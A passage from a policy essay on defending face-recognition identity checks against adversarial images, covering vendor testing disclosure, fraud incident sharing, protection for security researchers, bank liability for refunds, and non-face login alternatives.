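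Paul Heim of FIDO has raised the main objection, which is that requirements have to be feasible for vendors. Raff and colleagues advise against robust models, but this is a weaker objection here because a test doesn't oblige anyone to buy one and might show that buying one would waste money.

A sensible compromise is to require every supplier to disclose whether its product has had an adaptive test and what the result was. Disclosure costs almost nothing. Certification schemes could then require the test itself only for the most widely used products.

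### Sharing incident reports

Operators can't know whether criminals use adversarial patterns if each victim keeps its evidence private. Apruzzese and colleagues want better ways to recognise adversarial examples after an attack, and shared reports would give investigators more cases to examine. NIST already requires identity services to tell the organisations that rely on them about suspected and confirmed fraud, and recommends sharing security information more widely.

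NIST also acknowledges the main objection, that regulations or policy may complicate sharing information between organisations. US banks' reports to the Treasury are confidential by law, so other banks and the supplier of a faulty product get no direct warning from them. Publishing details of an attack could also help other criminals copy it.

Privacy rules can make fraud harder to investigate. When a face activates an authenticator, volume B requires the system to erase the image after the login. If the owner discovers the fraud a week later, investigators have no picture to examine for a calculated pattern. Storing every login picture would be a mistake, since a large collection of faces is itself a target. But a bank could keep pictures from account applications for a limited time, and share only the product version, the route of the attack and whether the same input appeared more than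 once. The Treasury should also use a separate label for calculated images, even if few banks could apply it reliably at first.

### Protecting researchers who report weaknesses

Several of the strongest tests of commercial products, including those by Yang and colleagues and by MITRE, don't name the products, perhaps partly out of legal caution. Buyers therefore learn that some products are weak without learning whether theirs is one of them.

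In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy doesn't excuse people who act in bad faith, for instance by extorting a product's owner, even if they call their work research. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account for breaking its terms.

The protection could extend to such lawsuits if researchers used only their own or consenting people's faces, took no money or data, and gave the supplier time to respond. Trend Micro's study of door terminals shows the benefit of reporting flaws to suppliers, since one manufacturer fixed a flaw after the team reported it. Flaws in a trained model may take longer to fix than flaws in ordinary software, so the waiting period for them should be longer. It still needs an end date, or suppliers could keep buyers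 uninformed indefinitely.

### Making someone pay for the losses

Liability would give operators a direct reason to improve their checks. Britain has tried this for a related kind of fraud. Since October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund most people who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The regulator argued that this would encourage both to prevent fraud. A bank that let a fraudster open an account with a false selfie can now owe half the refund if a victim is tricked into sending money to that account.

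Payment firms objected that refunds could make customers less careful. That objection is weak when the fraud starts with a face check, because a person whose photograph was misused by a stranger had no chance to be careful. A stronger objection is that liability can make face checks worse for honest users. In the earlier example of a bank choosing a robust model, doubling the cost of a successful attack to $10,000 would raise the largest acceptable loss of accuracy from 2.4 to about 4.7 percentage points, and genuine customers would be rejected more often.

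It is also hard to decide who was at fault, because the supplier may have sold a weak model or the bank may have loosened its threshold. It seems fairest for the bank to compensate the victim promptly, then recover the money from the supplier if the product performed worse than the contract specified. That would give banks a reason to put adversarial tests in their contracts.

### Keeping an alternative to the face

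NIST requires a non-biometric option for every login, and China requires an alternative to face checks in most cases. An alternative helps people whom the software wrongly rejects. If attackers learn to fool the face check, it also lets the operator switch that check off without locking everyone out.

In comments to NIST on remote identity proofing, Turbeville objects that methods other than face checks don't stop large-scale fraud. A fraudster can pair stolen identity details with a convincing counterfeit document showing their own face, and repeat this under many names. Turbeville argues that only a face check combined with a search for duplicate faces can stop this, and that the savings could pay for better help for people who have trouble with the face check.

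The argument is persuasive where fraudsters reuse their own faces, but "only" is too strong. A duplicate search can miss blended portraits, and a branch visit also limits how many accounts one person can open, though at a higher cost. An alternative is riskiest when a fraudster can use it thousands of times from home, as with questions about personal details that are for sale online. A bank can keep a non-face route without inviting such fraud by making that route slower, limiting what a new account can do, and applying the same cross-account checks to applicants on both routes.
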